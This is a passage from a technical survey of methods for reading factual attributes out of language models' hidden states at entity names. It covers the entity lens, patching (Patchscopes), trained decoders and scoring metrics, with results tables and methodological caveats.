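Which version is more useful depends on the attribute. The subtraction removes the word for Russia's continent, so someone who wants that attribute needs the noncontrastive lens. It keeps everything the model is likely to produce about a country in this context, including what is true of most countries.

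### Multiplying by a Jacobian without building it

Both formulas use only the product of each Jacobian with a vector, which takes less computation than building the full matrix one coordinate at a time. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, one such product takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function.

The entity lens requires one product per reference for each entity it reads, so eight references require eight products per entity. The full matrices can be reused across entities, but they would require less computation only when reading more entities than the state has coordinates.

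Most deep learning software is built around the backward pass, which multiplies by the transpose of the Jacobian. Given a vector $v$, it returns $J^\top v$. *Double-backward*, the method that Rohweder and colleagues use, obtains $Ju$ from two backward passes:

$$g(v) = \nabla_h \langle v, f(h) \rangle = J^\top v, \qquad \nabla_v \langle g(v), u \rangle = J u$$

The first pass treats $v$ as a free variable. Its result $g$ is linear in $v$, so the derivative in the second pass doesn't depend on the value of $v$, and transposing the matrix a second time restores $J$. For example, take

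$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $g(v) = (v_1,\ 2v_1 + v_2)$, and its dot product with $u$ is $u_1 v_1 + 2u_2 v_1 + u_2 v_2$. Differentiating with respect to $v_1$ and $v_2$ gives $(u_1 + 2u_2,\ u_2)$, which is $Ju$.

Rohweder and colleagues credit the construction to Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, which showed how to multiply a vector by a matrix of second derivatives with about as much computation as one gradient. The blog post *A new trick* (2017) derives the version for Jacobians and says that specialists probably knew it already. The double-backward method is slower than forward-mode differentiation, which computes $Ju$ directly and which PyTorch's documentation recommends. It also rules out the optimised attention code that models normally run on, because that code doesn't support second derivatives.

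This shortcut adds only rounding error. The lens is approximate because it uses derivatives taken at other entities.

### The choice of reference entities

The contrastive lens subtracts what the references share, which can include the answer. If we replace the guitarists in the numerical example with two trumpeters whose states are $(2, 1)$ and $(2.2, 1)$, and keep the same Jacobians, the differences from the new subject become $(0, 0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and the lens returns $(-0.1, 0.4)$. "Guitar" now ranks first, although the subject's state hasn't changed.

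Rohweder and colleagues measured this effect on native languages. They took 100 people from the dataset, 69 of them French speakers, and set aside eight French speakers and eight others as references. That left 61 French speakers and 23 others for testing. They then read the same French speakers with four different sets of references and recorded the rank of the token "French".

| Reference set | Median rank of "French", contrastive | Median rank of "French", noncontrastive |
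|---|---|---|
| 8 non-French | 47 | 64 |
| 8 from other relations | 102 | 70 |
| 4 French, 4 non-French | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French | 665 | 55 |

Under the contrastive lens, the rank got steadily worse as the number of French references rose from zero to four to eight, and this held individually for 52 of the 61 subjects. Under the noncontrastive lens, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82, and the all-French set gave the best result. Both lenses used Jacobians taken at the same people, so the subtraction must have caused the collapse.

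The pattern was reversed for the 23 non-French subjects. The contrastive lens put the model's answer at a median rank of about 6 with eight French references and about 93 with eight non-French references. Whether a set of references reveals a person's native language can therefore depend on the person.

The subtracted term doesn't decode to the answer. For the French references, the average of $J_i s_i$ decoded to "Cin", "La", "Une" and "fils", which are French words or parts of words. Rohweder and colleagues note that the prompt is about what these people are known for, not what language they speak. The subtraction lowers the score of the token "French" because that token lies partly along the same direction as these French words and fragments.

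Choosing references at random wouldn't solve the problem, since eight people drawn at random from these 100 would include five or six French speakers on average. A more careful choice can't suit every relation either, because references who speak different languages may still share a profession or a continent. Rohweder and colleagues therefore prefer the noncontrastive version, although they report their main result for the contrastive one.

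### What the lens retrieves

To score the lens, Rohweder and colleagues look up the rank $\mathrm{rk}$ of the model's answer in the lens's output. A relation's score is

$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}_e\, \log_{10} \mathrm{rk}(m_e),$$

where $m_e$ is the model's answer for entity $e$. A score of −1 therefore means a median rank of about 10, and −2 a median rank of about 100.

The best score was −0.48 (a median rank of about 3), for the country a city is in. The worst was −4.50 (a median rank of about 30,000), for a company's chief executive. The lens does little better than chance on chief executives, since OLMo-3-7B has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and a random ordering would put the answer at around 50,000. The median rank was about 20 for the birthplace suggested by a first name and about 50 for a musician's instrument.

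The table gives these ranks for 14 relations, along with two measures that use the gold object instead of the model's answer: how often the object is in the lens's top five, and how prominent it is in the model's free text.

| Relation | Median rank of model's answer | Object in lens's top five | Object in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 3 | 71% | 96% |
| Person's sport | 17 | 36% | 69% |
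| Landmark's country | 49 | 30% | 56% |
| Star's constellation | 3,200 | 6% | 48% |
| Person's university | 24,000 | 0% | 32% |
| Country's capital | 7 | 42% | 29% |
| Person's occupation | 550 | 12% | 25% |
| Company's headquarters | 17,000 | 2% | 23% |
| Product's company | 76 | 19% | 22% |
| Country's largest city | 6 | 42% | 21% |
| Country's currency | 31,000 | 3% | 20% |
| Person's father | 5,100 | 1% | 11% |
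| Person's mother | 15,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 7,900 | 1% | 6% |

For many relations, the lens isn't a practical way to look up a fact. Even for athletes' sports, the answer is usually in the top few dozen tokens but in the top five only about a third of the time, so a reader who didn't know the sport would have to pick it out from a list of other associations. The very low rank for universities is partly due to the scoring, because the model's answer is often just the word "University".

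The lens tends to retrieve the same kinds of fact that appear in the model's free text about an entity. Across the 14 relations, the top-five rate and prominence had a rank correlation of 0.57. Rohweder and colleagues use this to check whether the lens reads what the model associates with an entity, since they measure prominence from generated text and not from hidden states. The check is less independent than this suggests, because one of the two openings for the free text, "{} is best known for", is almost the same as the lens's own prompt. With that opening, the lens approximates the first step of generating the text it is compared with.

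There are exceptions in both directions. Capitals and largest cities appear in the lens's top five more often than in the free text, so the hidden state at the name can make an attribute available that the text usually omits. The model's text mentions constellations for nearly half of the stars, but the lens rarely ranks them highly.

### Predicting which relations are linear

Relations with good lens scores also tend to have faithful LREs. Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness. The noncontrastive version had a similar correlation, 0.765. The plain logit lens's correlation was only 0.21, though it compared more favorably with the other two lenses in some of the other six models that Rohweder and colleagues tested.

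The lens receives neither the relation's wording nor examples of its objects, so an athlete's reading comes from the same neutral prompt whether the LRE to be predicted concerns the athlete's sport or their mother. The lens scores still separate these two cases well, with the LRE 95% faithful for sports and 7% for mothers. Other predictions clearly miss. For example, the lens scored a country's currency almost as badly as a company's chief executive, but the LRE for currencies was much more faithful.

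Rohweder and colleagues checked whether something simpler could produce the correlation:

- **Entity type.** Eleven of the 28 relations are about people, so one type could have dominated the result. They left out each type in turn, and the correlation stayed between 0.696 and 0.799.
- **Answer frequency.** Common tokens might be easy for both the lens and the LRE. They estimated the model's general preference for each answer from its average log probability after ten short, generic openings. This was nearly unrelated to either measure, and removing its influence left a correlation of 0.755.

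They also controlled for the number of subjects that share an object. This strengthened the correlation only slightly overall, but it matters for relations at the extremes.

The prediction still depends partly on the relation, because scoring the lens requires the model's answer to a question about that relation. An experimenter can predict whether an LRE will work without computing one, but still has to query the model.

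The references may also carry some information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues specify only that references share the subject's type, but the experiments appear to draw them from the relation's own list of subjects. Everyone on the list for professional sports is an athlete, and Jacobians taken at athletes may favor sports more than those taken at actors. The test on native languages suggests that this effect can be small. Replacing the references with people from other relations left the noncontrastive rank of "French" at 70, within the range of the other reference sets.

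The correlation across the 28 relations is based on fewer than 28 independent observations, because several relations share subjects and some share many answers. Rohweder and colleagues also left the Jacobian lens out of the readouts they compared, so it's unclear how much the entity lens gains from averaging over entities of one type instead of over general text.

### Salience as an explanation

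Rohweder and colleagues propose that some LREs work better than others mostly because of differences in the subject's state, rather than differences in the relations themselves. On the alternative explanation, the model may compute a capital in a roughly linear way and a father in a more complicated one. An attribute is *salient* if the name alone readily evokes it. If "Paris" is already prominent in the state for "France", a linear map only has to carry it to the output, but it has little to pick up when a father's name is barely present in the subject's state.

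This fits both the enrichment account and what Christ and colleagues found when they swapped LREs between relations. If a map mostly extracts a general property such as "country", a readout that isn't given the relation could find the same property, provided it is prominent in the state.

The correlation doesn't establish that salience is the cause. A fact that is frequent in the training data may become both salient and linearly decodable without one causing the other. The control for answer frequency doesn't rule this out, because it measures the model's preference for a token, not how often the object occurs in training documents, which also correlates with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that an LRE uses the same part of the state as their lens. They partly address this in another experiment by substituting the lens's output for the subject term of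 an LRE.

Salience also can't be the whole explanation if the wording of the relation matters. The hidden state at the name in "Miles Davis plays the" doesn't depend on the words after it, so rephrasing the end of the prompt changes only how the model uses that state. The small effect of rewording that Hernandez and colleagues found fits salience better than the more varied effects that Valer and colleagues found.

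Finally, "known for" covers only part of what a state may contain. A first name can clearly indicate a gender, although no one would say the name is known for it. A poor lens score under this prompt therefore shows only that the model wouldn't produce the attribute in that context, and the state may still contain it.

### Individual facts

The lens is a much weaker predictor of which facts within a relation an LRE will get right. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues correlated the rank of the model's answer under the lens with its rank under the LRE across subjects. If salience explained linearity at this level too, the sports LRE should work best for people whose sport ranks highly under the lens. The correlations ranged from −0.401 to 0.664, with a median of 0.235.

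They attribute much of this to faults in the dataset. One is what they call *reference competition*, where the model associates a name with a different entity from the one the dataset intends. ("Reference" here means what a name refers to, not the reference entities of the lens.) The examples come from reading the lens's top tokens:

| Subject in the dataset | Some of the lens's top tokens | Likely source |
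|---|---|---|
| Rolf Thommessen, listed as an actor | whistlebl | A Norwegian law firm, Thommessen, associated with whistleblowing |
| Barry Sobel, an actor | Jewish, Israel, Holocaust | Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi |
| rho01 Cnc, a star | machining, CNC, manufacturing | Computerised numerical control, a way of operating machine tools |

In each case, the last few tokens of the name seem to determine which entity the model represents, and the first name or prefix doesn't correct it. This would also explain the poor results for constellations.

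An LRE can be right on such names when the lens is wrong. The eight solved examples before the name may all be of actors, and the anchor favors typical occupations, so both the model and the LRE can produce "actor" without any information specific to Barry Sobel. This may be why occupations had the second-lowest correlation, at −0.388. Universities had the lowest, at −0.401, partly because of the uninformative answer "University".

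These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a few examples. Rohweder and colleagues didn't count how many names the model misidentifies or show that the correlations improve when those names are removed. The correlation can also be strong between relations but weak within each one. Sports may be more salient than fathers for nearly everyone, while the differences between athletes may be mostly noise.

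The failures do show that the lens can help detect when the model hasn't recognised an entity, such as when the top tokens for a star are about machine tools. An LRE for constellations would hide this by returning a constellation anyway.

### Sensitivity to the neutral prompt

The exact prompt can make a large difference. When Rohweder and colleagues applied the contrastive lens to Qwen3 8B with the prompt that had worked for OLMo-3-7B, the correlation with LRE faithfulness was only 0.343. They then tried seven variations of the prompt and left everything else unchanged.

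| Neutral prompt | Correlation with LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|
| {} is | 0.236 |
| {} | 0.248 |
| {} is known for | 0.343 |
| {} can be described as | 0.430 |
| A line break, then "{} is known for" | 0.665 |
| Facts about {}: | 0.673 |
| Information about {}: | 0.700 |
| Entity: {} is known for | 0.733 |

All four prompts that start with the name did worse than all four that put something before it, even when that was only a line break. Rohweder and colleagues added the line break because they had noticed unusually large hidden states at the first position in the text.

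*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes where these states come from. In many transformers, an early layer adds very large values to a few coordinates of the first token's state, and one of the last layers cancels them. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it the same way in every text and moves its state toward the direction that triggers the spike. In Qwen3 8B, 99.93% of the vocabulary produces such a spike when placed first. The values appear in the seventh of 36 layers and persist almost to the end, so they are present at layer 19, where the lens reads the state.

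The spike hides the word underneath it. Before each attention or MLP step, the model divides the state $h$ by its length:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. If a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest, they account for nearly all of the vector's length, and the division shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors for different tokens with spikes become nearly identical after this step.

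When a prompt starts with a country name that is a single token, the state at that token is therefore almost uninformative. Countries with names of several tokens are less affected, because the lens reads the last token of the name, which isn't in first position. This is a particular problem for the contrastive lens, because the difference between a state with a spike and one without is almost entirely the spike, whichever two countries are compared. A line break at the start of the prompt moves the name out of first position without changing its tokens.

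OLMo-3-7B may have needed no such correction because of its design. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a form of normalisation that they credit to OLMo's developers, and its largest values were about 40 times smaller than those in their standard model.

Position doesn't account for all the variation in the table. Among the prompts that start with the name, the correlation ranged from 0.236 to 0.430. Words before a name change its position, but they can also affect the hidden state at the name. "Entity:" or "Facts about" may lead the model to retrieve facts sooner. Rohweder and colleagues used the line break, not the prompt with the highest correlation, for their main result on this model, but they chose it after seeing the low initial value. They haven't run a similar comparison of layers. They suggest that an average over several neutral prompts might measure salience more broadly than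 one prompt.

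## Inserting the entity's hidden state into another prompt

The readouts described so far mostly return rankings of single tokens, whereas patching generates text. The experimenter takes the hidden state for an entity, substitutes it for the state of a word in a different prompt, and lets the model continue the text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this a *Patchscope*. An LRE approximates the model's later layers with a linear map, but patching runs the layers themselves, so it can recover attributes that no linear map finds. The results are also harder to interpret, because those layers store facts of their own.

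### The procedure

Suppose that we want to know whether GPT-J's state for "United States" yields the country's largest city.

1. Run the model on a *source prompt*, which can be any text that mentions the United States. Save the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at the token "States", at source layer $\ell$.
2. Start a second run on a *target prompt*, "The largest city in x".
3. At target layer $\ell^*$, replace the state at "x" with the saved one.
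4. Let the remaining layers finish, have the model generate text, and look for "New York City".

Step 3 is the operation

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the state in the second run, $i^*$ is the position of "x", and $f$ is an optional mapping. Within one model, $f$ usually leaves the state unchanged and the method needs no training. To patch between different models, researchers usually have to learn $f$ from examples.

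The source prompt and source layer determine what the saved state contains. The second run has no access to the source text, so all information specific to that text must come from this one vector. The target prompt supplies the question. Its last word is "x", so attention at that position can combine the relation, "the largest city in", with the inserted state.

The target layer determines how much of the network processes the state. A state inserted at an early layer passes through nearly the whole network. If the experimenter inserts it at the last layer, only the unembedding is left, so the target prompt has no effect and the result is the logit lens.

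Replacing the state at layer $\ell^*$ doesn't remove the placeholder completely. The model's states for the letter "x" remain in the layers below, and tokens generated later can attend to them. The later the target layer, the more of the placeholder remains, and the generated text may be about the letter "x".

### Extracting attributes in GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on the 12 relations and 1,453 data points they had kept from the shared dataset, all based on facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they took up to five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, cut each to at most 20 tokens, and saved the hidden state at the subject's last token. The target prompt named the relation and ended in "x".

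They compared this with a logistic regression probe, which they trained and tested by three-fold cross-validation. The percentages below are averages over source layers.

| Relation | Probe | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Food's country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
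| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| Position in a sport | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Athlete's professional sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Object's general category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

Patching was significantly better on the first six relations and significantly worse only on the last. Its loss on professional sports was not significant, with a p-value of 0.054 against the threshold of 0.004 that the researchers set to allow for 12 comparisons. These tests treat the accuracy at each layer as a separate observation, although neighbouring layers of one model, tested on the same facts, give similar results. There is therefore less independent evidence than the p-values imply.

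Patching's largest gains over the probe partly reflect the limits of the probe's training data. Almost every company has its own chief executive, so the right name is usually not in that data. Six of the 12 relations also had fewer than 40 data points. In a longer list of results, the probe scored zero on capitals, largest cities and fathers, while patching scored 61.6%, 67.8% and 25.3%. The probe came closest to patching, or beat it, mostly on relations where many subjects share an object, such as athletes who play the same sport.

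The 47.8% for chief executives is more surprising given that the LRE never exceeded 6% on this relation in the same model. The gap may exist because the later layers retrieve the executive's name through a nonlinear computation, which patching runs in full and the LRE can only approximate.

Another is the lenient scoring, which counts a success if any of GPT-J's 28 target layers yields the object. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of mentioning the right object, at least one of 28 attempts would succeed 57% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a particular person's name is much less likely to appear by chance than "solid" or "liquid". But for relations with few possible objects, this rule could account for a good part of the score.

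Success also depended on the layers and was highest when both the source and target layers were early or middle ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline at late source layers to the state's shift toward predicting the next word, and the decline at late target layers to the leftover placeholder.

### Describing an entity layer by layer

Patching can show which entity a state represents if the target prompt asks for a description instead of one attribute. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three solved examples, including "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", followed by "x". They inserted each state at the layer it came from.

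For the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales", the hidden state was read at the last token in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model built on Meta's LLaMA.

| Layer | What the generated text describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work |

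The state at "Wales" first represents the country and then incorporates earlier words in the name. In Pythia 12B, the last token of "Alexander the Great" yielded Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash of 1929, and Alexander only at layer 5. In Vicuna, the output for "Paris Hilton" changed from a type of pasta to the hotel chain to the celebrity. Rohweder and colleagues found names for which the model never seems to complete this process, such as that of an actor whose surname evokes a law firm.

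From layer 7 onward, the text for Paris Hilton described "x" and no longer described her. It read "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

To measure the process on more entities, the researchers used the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities. They patched states from the first ten layers and compared the generated descriptions with short ones from Wikipedia. The comparison used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For the Vicuna models, similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because of the placeholder. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. A low score could mean that the state doesn't identify a rare entity, or that it does but the model has little information about it.

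Patching states from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version generally produced better descriptions than patching them back into the smaller model. The descriptions are easier to read, but they also draw on the larger model's knowledge, so they may include facts that the smaller model never learned.

### Identity or attribute

The same problem exists within a single model. After six layers, the state for "Diana, Princess of Wales" led Vicuna to mention her dates and her charity work. The state may contain these facts, or it may contain only enough to identify Diana, with the remaining 34 layers looking up the rest as they would if her name were in the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful extraction doesn't mean the state explicitly encodes the attribute, only that the model can compute it from the state.

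The layer pattern in GPT-J suggests that such lookups are common. Geva and colleagues' attribute rate rises through the network as the MLPs enrich the entity's state, but patching already works well from early source layers. When an early state that identifies the entity is inserted at an early target layer, the MLPs can enrich it in the second run. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the attribute rate is least reliable in early layers.

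Another experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues depends on this kind of lookup. They gave Vicuna two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" should represent Microsoft, and they inserted it after "The current CEO of". For half of the 46 questions, this gave the right answer with at least one pair of layers, compared with about 20% when the model continued the question normally. The method works here because the later layers can supply the chief executive's name, so a right answer doesn't show that the inserted state already contained it.

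Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) study this objection in the most detail, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their simplest test prompts the model with the source text and the question, without patching. On six of the relations, Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of questions correctly this way, compared with 38% with patching. Ministral 8B answered 68% correctly without patching and 27% with it.

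They argue that patching should beat the text-only baseline if it used privileged knowledge. That standard seems too strict for judging what a hidden state contains. The source and target are the same model, so a perfect readout of its knowledge would roughly match the model's own answers rather than beat them. The baseline does show that tests on these relations can't distinguish a state containing "dollar" from one containing only "United States", because a model given just the name does at least as well.

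A second test used a separate model trained to reconstruct the source text from a single state at layer 15. Llama then answered from the reconstruction and averaged about 31% on the six relations, not far below patching. Patching averaged under 10% when restricted to the same source layer and one target layer. The reconstructions were rough. For example, the model turned the state for a text about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into a text about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Even so, a state holds enough of the input text to answer some questions, even if it doesn't store the attribute itself.

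Distinguishing the two cases requires changing what one of the runs can know or compute.

| Control | If the state contains the attribute | If it contains only the identity |
|---|---|---|
| The source model knows the fact and the target model doesn't | Patching finds it | Patching fails |
| The target model knows the fact and the source model doesn't | Patching fails | Patching finds it |
| Insertion at late target layers | Patching still finds it | Patching fails |
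| A source run without the early MLP updates | Patching fails | Patching still finds it |

Li and colleagues ran versions of the first two. The GPT-J results cover the third, since success did fall at late target layers. This is weak evidence for the identity account, because the placeholder interferes more at those layers and the model may have too few layers left to extract an attribute that is present. For the fourth, one could patch states from runs like those in which Geva and colleagues removed early MLP updates. But a failure would be ambiguous, because the early MLPs may also help the model work out which entity a name refers to.

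### Giving the two models different knowledge

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six attributes each: a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a source model on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. They then took hidden states from the prompt "My name is [person's name]" and patched them into a model without this fine-tuning.

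In the plain version, the attributes fit the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket, which a model could predict from his name alone. The shuffled version gives the same names other people's attributes, so Aziz is from France and likes skiing. In this version, patching should return the shuffled attributes if it reads what the source model learned, and the original ones if the target model relies on associations with the name.

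| Accuracy for the shuffled source model (%) | Country | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, scored on the shuffled attributes it learned | 9 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Patching, scored on the original attributes | 14 | 39 | 41 | 47 |
| Prompting 32 times without any state, scored on the shuffled attributes | 3 | 7 | 19 | 19 |

In all four categories, patching matched the original attributes more often than the different ones the source model had learned. For food and drink, it scored 1% or less on both. To imitate the lenient scoring, the researchers prompted a model 32 times, once for each of Llama's layers, and counted a success if any output was right. The resulting scores, in the last row of the table, were close to the patching scores, so most of the apparent successes on sports and board games could be lucky guesses.

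A third version used invented names and invented attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna from the country of Veloria. The source model had learned to complete 50% to 92% of these, depending on the attribute, but patching scored zero on all six attributes. The identity account predicts this result, but we would also expect it if the state did encode "Veloria", because the target model had never seen that word as a country's name and might not be able to produce it.

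To deal with this, the researchers made a larger set of 200 invented people with at most ten possible values per attribute. They taught the source model about all 200 and the target model about 160, so the target model knew the invented words but not the facts about the other 40. On those 40, patching averaged 35% accuracy, and a logistic probe trained on the source model's states at layer 15 averaged 25%. The probe's low accuracy suggests that the states held little information about the attributes, though 160 examples may also have been too few for the probe to find it.

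Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, taking states from a model that had not been trained on any of the invented people and patching them into a target model that had. The average score was 37%, slightly higher than before, so the source model's knowledge made no visible difference. They conclude that the target model was using its own knowledge. Guessing could also explain both results, since the target model had 32 attempts at questions with ten or fewer possible answers.

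These experiments are evidence that a patched answer doesn't reliably show what the source model has learned, but they don't establish where an ordinary model stores well-known facts. A model that learns 72 biographies through fine-tuning may retrieve them in later layers than facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining. If so, the hidden state at a name from those biographies would lack the invented attributes even if the state at "Miles Davis" contained "trumpet".

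### Sensitivity to wording and implementation

Small changes to the target prompt can change the answer. When Li and colleagues patched a state from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin into "The official currency of x", Llama's answer was the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. With "The monetary unit of x", its answer was the peso. Across all six relations, four such rewordings lowered patching accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but Li and colleagues tested them at a single source layer, where accuracy was already low.

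The same researchers found that average accuracy rose from 38% to 49% when they processed the cases one after another instead of in parallel on separate graphics cards. They attribute the gap to non-determinism and consider it a reason to prefer trained decoders. This 11-point gap is larger than most differences that a comparison of readouts would try to detect.

### Comparison with trained decoders

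Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, train a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's hidden states. Their 16,732 training examples pair states with questions and answers about instructions, goals and personas. None of the questions concern the relations in the test. They insert states from layer 15 into the copy's first layer, and fine-tuning teaches the copy to handle the difference in format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this fine-tuning as a remedy for a basic weakness of patching, which is that the target layer receives vectors unlike its normal inputs. It also questions how well the learned translation generalises.

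The table's first two columns of results are from Pan and colleagues, and the other three are from the replication by Li and colleagues. All the results come from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and are averaged over roughly the first 15 source layers.

| Relation (accuracy in %) | Patching | Trained decoder | Patching, replication | Trained decoder, replication | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
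| Country's currency | 24 | 87 | 31 | 79 | 82 |
| Food's country | 36 | 69 | 21 | 45 | 58 |
| Position in a sport | 51 | 65 | 41 | 66 | 59 |
| Athlete's professional sport | 29 | 90 | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| Product's company | 28 | 72 | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 25 | 39 | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| Average | 32 | 70 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

The trained decoder beat patching on every relation in both experiments. Pan and colleagues also report that it beat linear probes by 32 percentage points on average, but they copied the probe results from the earlier experiment on GPT-J, so that comparison mixes two models. The absolute numbers mean little, because the patching results for professional sports range from 29% to 73% in this table and reach 86% in the sequential run of the same replication.

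The comparison also favors the decoder because patching uses only one hidden state, while the decoder gets the states of every token in a phrase that contains the subject. Li and colleagues could reconstruct the original text almost word for word from the full set of states at layer 15. The decoder can therefore recover the subject's name and answer from its own knowledge, which would explain why its average equals that of a model that only reads the text.

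Training doesn't remove the identity problem. When Li and colleagues applied a trained decoder to a source model that had learned shuffled attributes, the decoder gave the country suggested by the person's name in 94% of cases and the country the source model had learned in 3%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate, but argue that it couldn't perform competitively on reading tasks if it did. The text-only results weaken that argument for factual relations, because a decoder can give correct facts without using what the source model has learned.

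Another of their tasks gives somewhat better evidence that decoders read the states. A hidden instruction tells the model to act as a famous person, and the decoder has to name that person using only states from the user's messages. On a hard set of 25 scientists, the decoder beat GPT-4, which received the text of the messages and replies, by 18.7 percentage points. The decoder must have found something in those states that the visible text didn't make clear, although the information came from the model's input rather than its stored facts.

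*Activation Oracles* criticises earlier trained decoders because they covered a narrow range of tasks and were tested in settings similar to their training. It trains on more varied data instead, which moves further from the training-free approach.

### Patching whole documents in a newer model

*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) applied training-free patching to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using scientific papers instead of entities. The researchers averaged a document's hidden states at one layer and inserted the average into a prompt. After trying various layers and numbers of insertion slots, they settled on layer 15 with eight slots.

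The prompt mattered here too. When the prompt was a request for the document's specific topic, the model generated a reply that the document was empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the generated text contained some weak information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Vectors from the paper's own trained method, inserted into the same model and prompt, caused this only once in 500 outputs, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the failures. Averaging hidden states over a document probably loses more information than reading one state at the end of a name, which limits what the result implies for entities.

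## Measuring agreement with the model's answers

How good a readout looks across several hundred entities depends on which metrics summarise the results. On OLMo-3-7B, the entity lens almost never ranks a person's university among its top five tokens, and it does little better than chance on chief executives. Its scores for 28 relations still correlate at more than 0.7 with LRE faithfulness, which is compatible with those weak results because the correlation measures something different.

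### The scores in use

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of subjects for which the readout's top token equals the model's answer. For an LRE, this score is called faithfulness. A high value means that the readout can predict the model's answers for similar subjects. The score doesn't measure whether those answers are correct, because agreement on a wrong answer also counts as a success.

A model can even answer questions about things that don't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four chat models about them. When asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered the United States. A readout that returned "United States" would agree with that model. The models invented answers more often for relations that a linear map fits well (correlations from 0.58 to 0.84). Top-1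 agreement may therefore be highest for the relations where models most often answer without knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, because Lu and colleagues fitted their maps to real subjects by regression and didn't apply them to the made-up ones.

Top-1 agreement also ignores near misses. Suppose a model gives "red" a 41% probability as an apple's colour and "green" 40%. A readout that ranks "green" first gets no credit. Valer and colleagues use KL divergence, which compares whole sets of probabilities and so would show only a small error. In some experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the model's top token. This measure penalises a confident miss more than a narrow one.

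The *rank of the model's answer* also gives partial credit. A median rank of 20 means the answer is in the top 20 for about half the subjects, but it doesn't measure how badly the readout does on the rest. The rank also depends on which tokens the answer is ranked against. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced an early benchmark of factual knowledge called LAMA, ranked the correct token within a fixed list of candidates. The entity lens ranks the answer against the model's whole vocabulary. If "trumpet" ranks 50th and none of the 49 tokens above it is an instrument, it would rank first on a list of instruments. Such a list makes the score look much better, but it also supplies information about the relation that the readout didn't have.

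A readout can achieve good ranks without reading the state, by favoring common tokens. In the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a version of the Jacobian lens that kept only the largest values beat the alternatives at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across all the prompts, and all nine were generic filler. The post is informal, but it is easy to count how many different tokens rank first for any readout.

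A *hit among the top k* is the natural score for someone who will read through a short list, but it is easy to achieve when there are few possible answers. The shared dataset lists only five professional sports, so a readout that returned those five for every athlete would score 100% with $k = 5$.

An *object found in generated text* shows that the model can produce the word in that context, but not that it connects the word with the relation. For example, a text about France may mention Paris because of a museum and never call it the capital. Longer texts and repeated attempts make a match more likely. In patching, the later layers may also supply the answer, so a match needs a control such as the text-only baseline of Li and colleagues.

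A *correlation across relations* reduces each relation to two numbers, such as the readout's median rank and the LRE's faithfulness, and compares how the two numbers order the relations. It can show that a readout distinguishes relations with faithful LREs from the others, but it does not measure success on individual subjects.

### Why a good correlation can accompany few correct readings

The following invented example compares two readouts on four relations.

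| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Median rank of the answer, readout A | Median rank of the answer, readout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 70% | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 3,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 10% | 30,000 | 2 |

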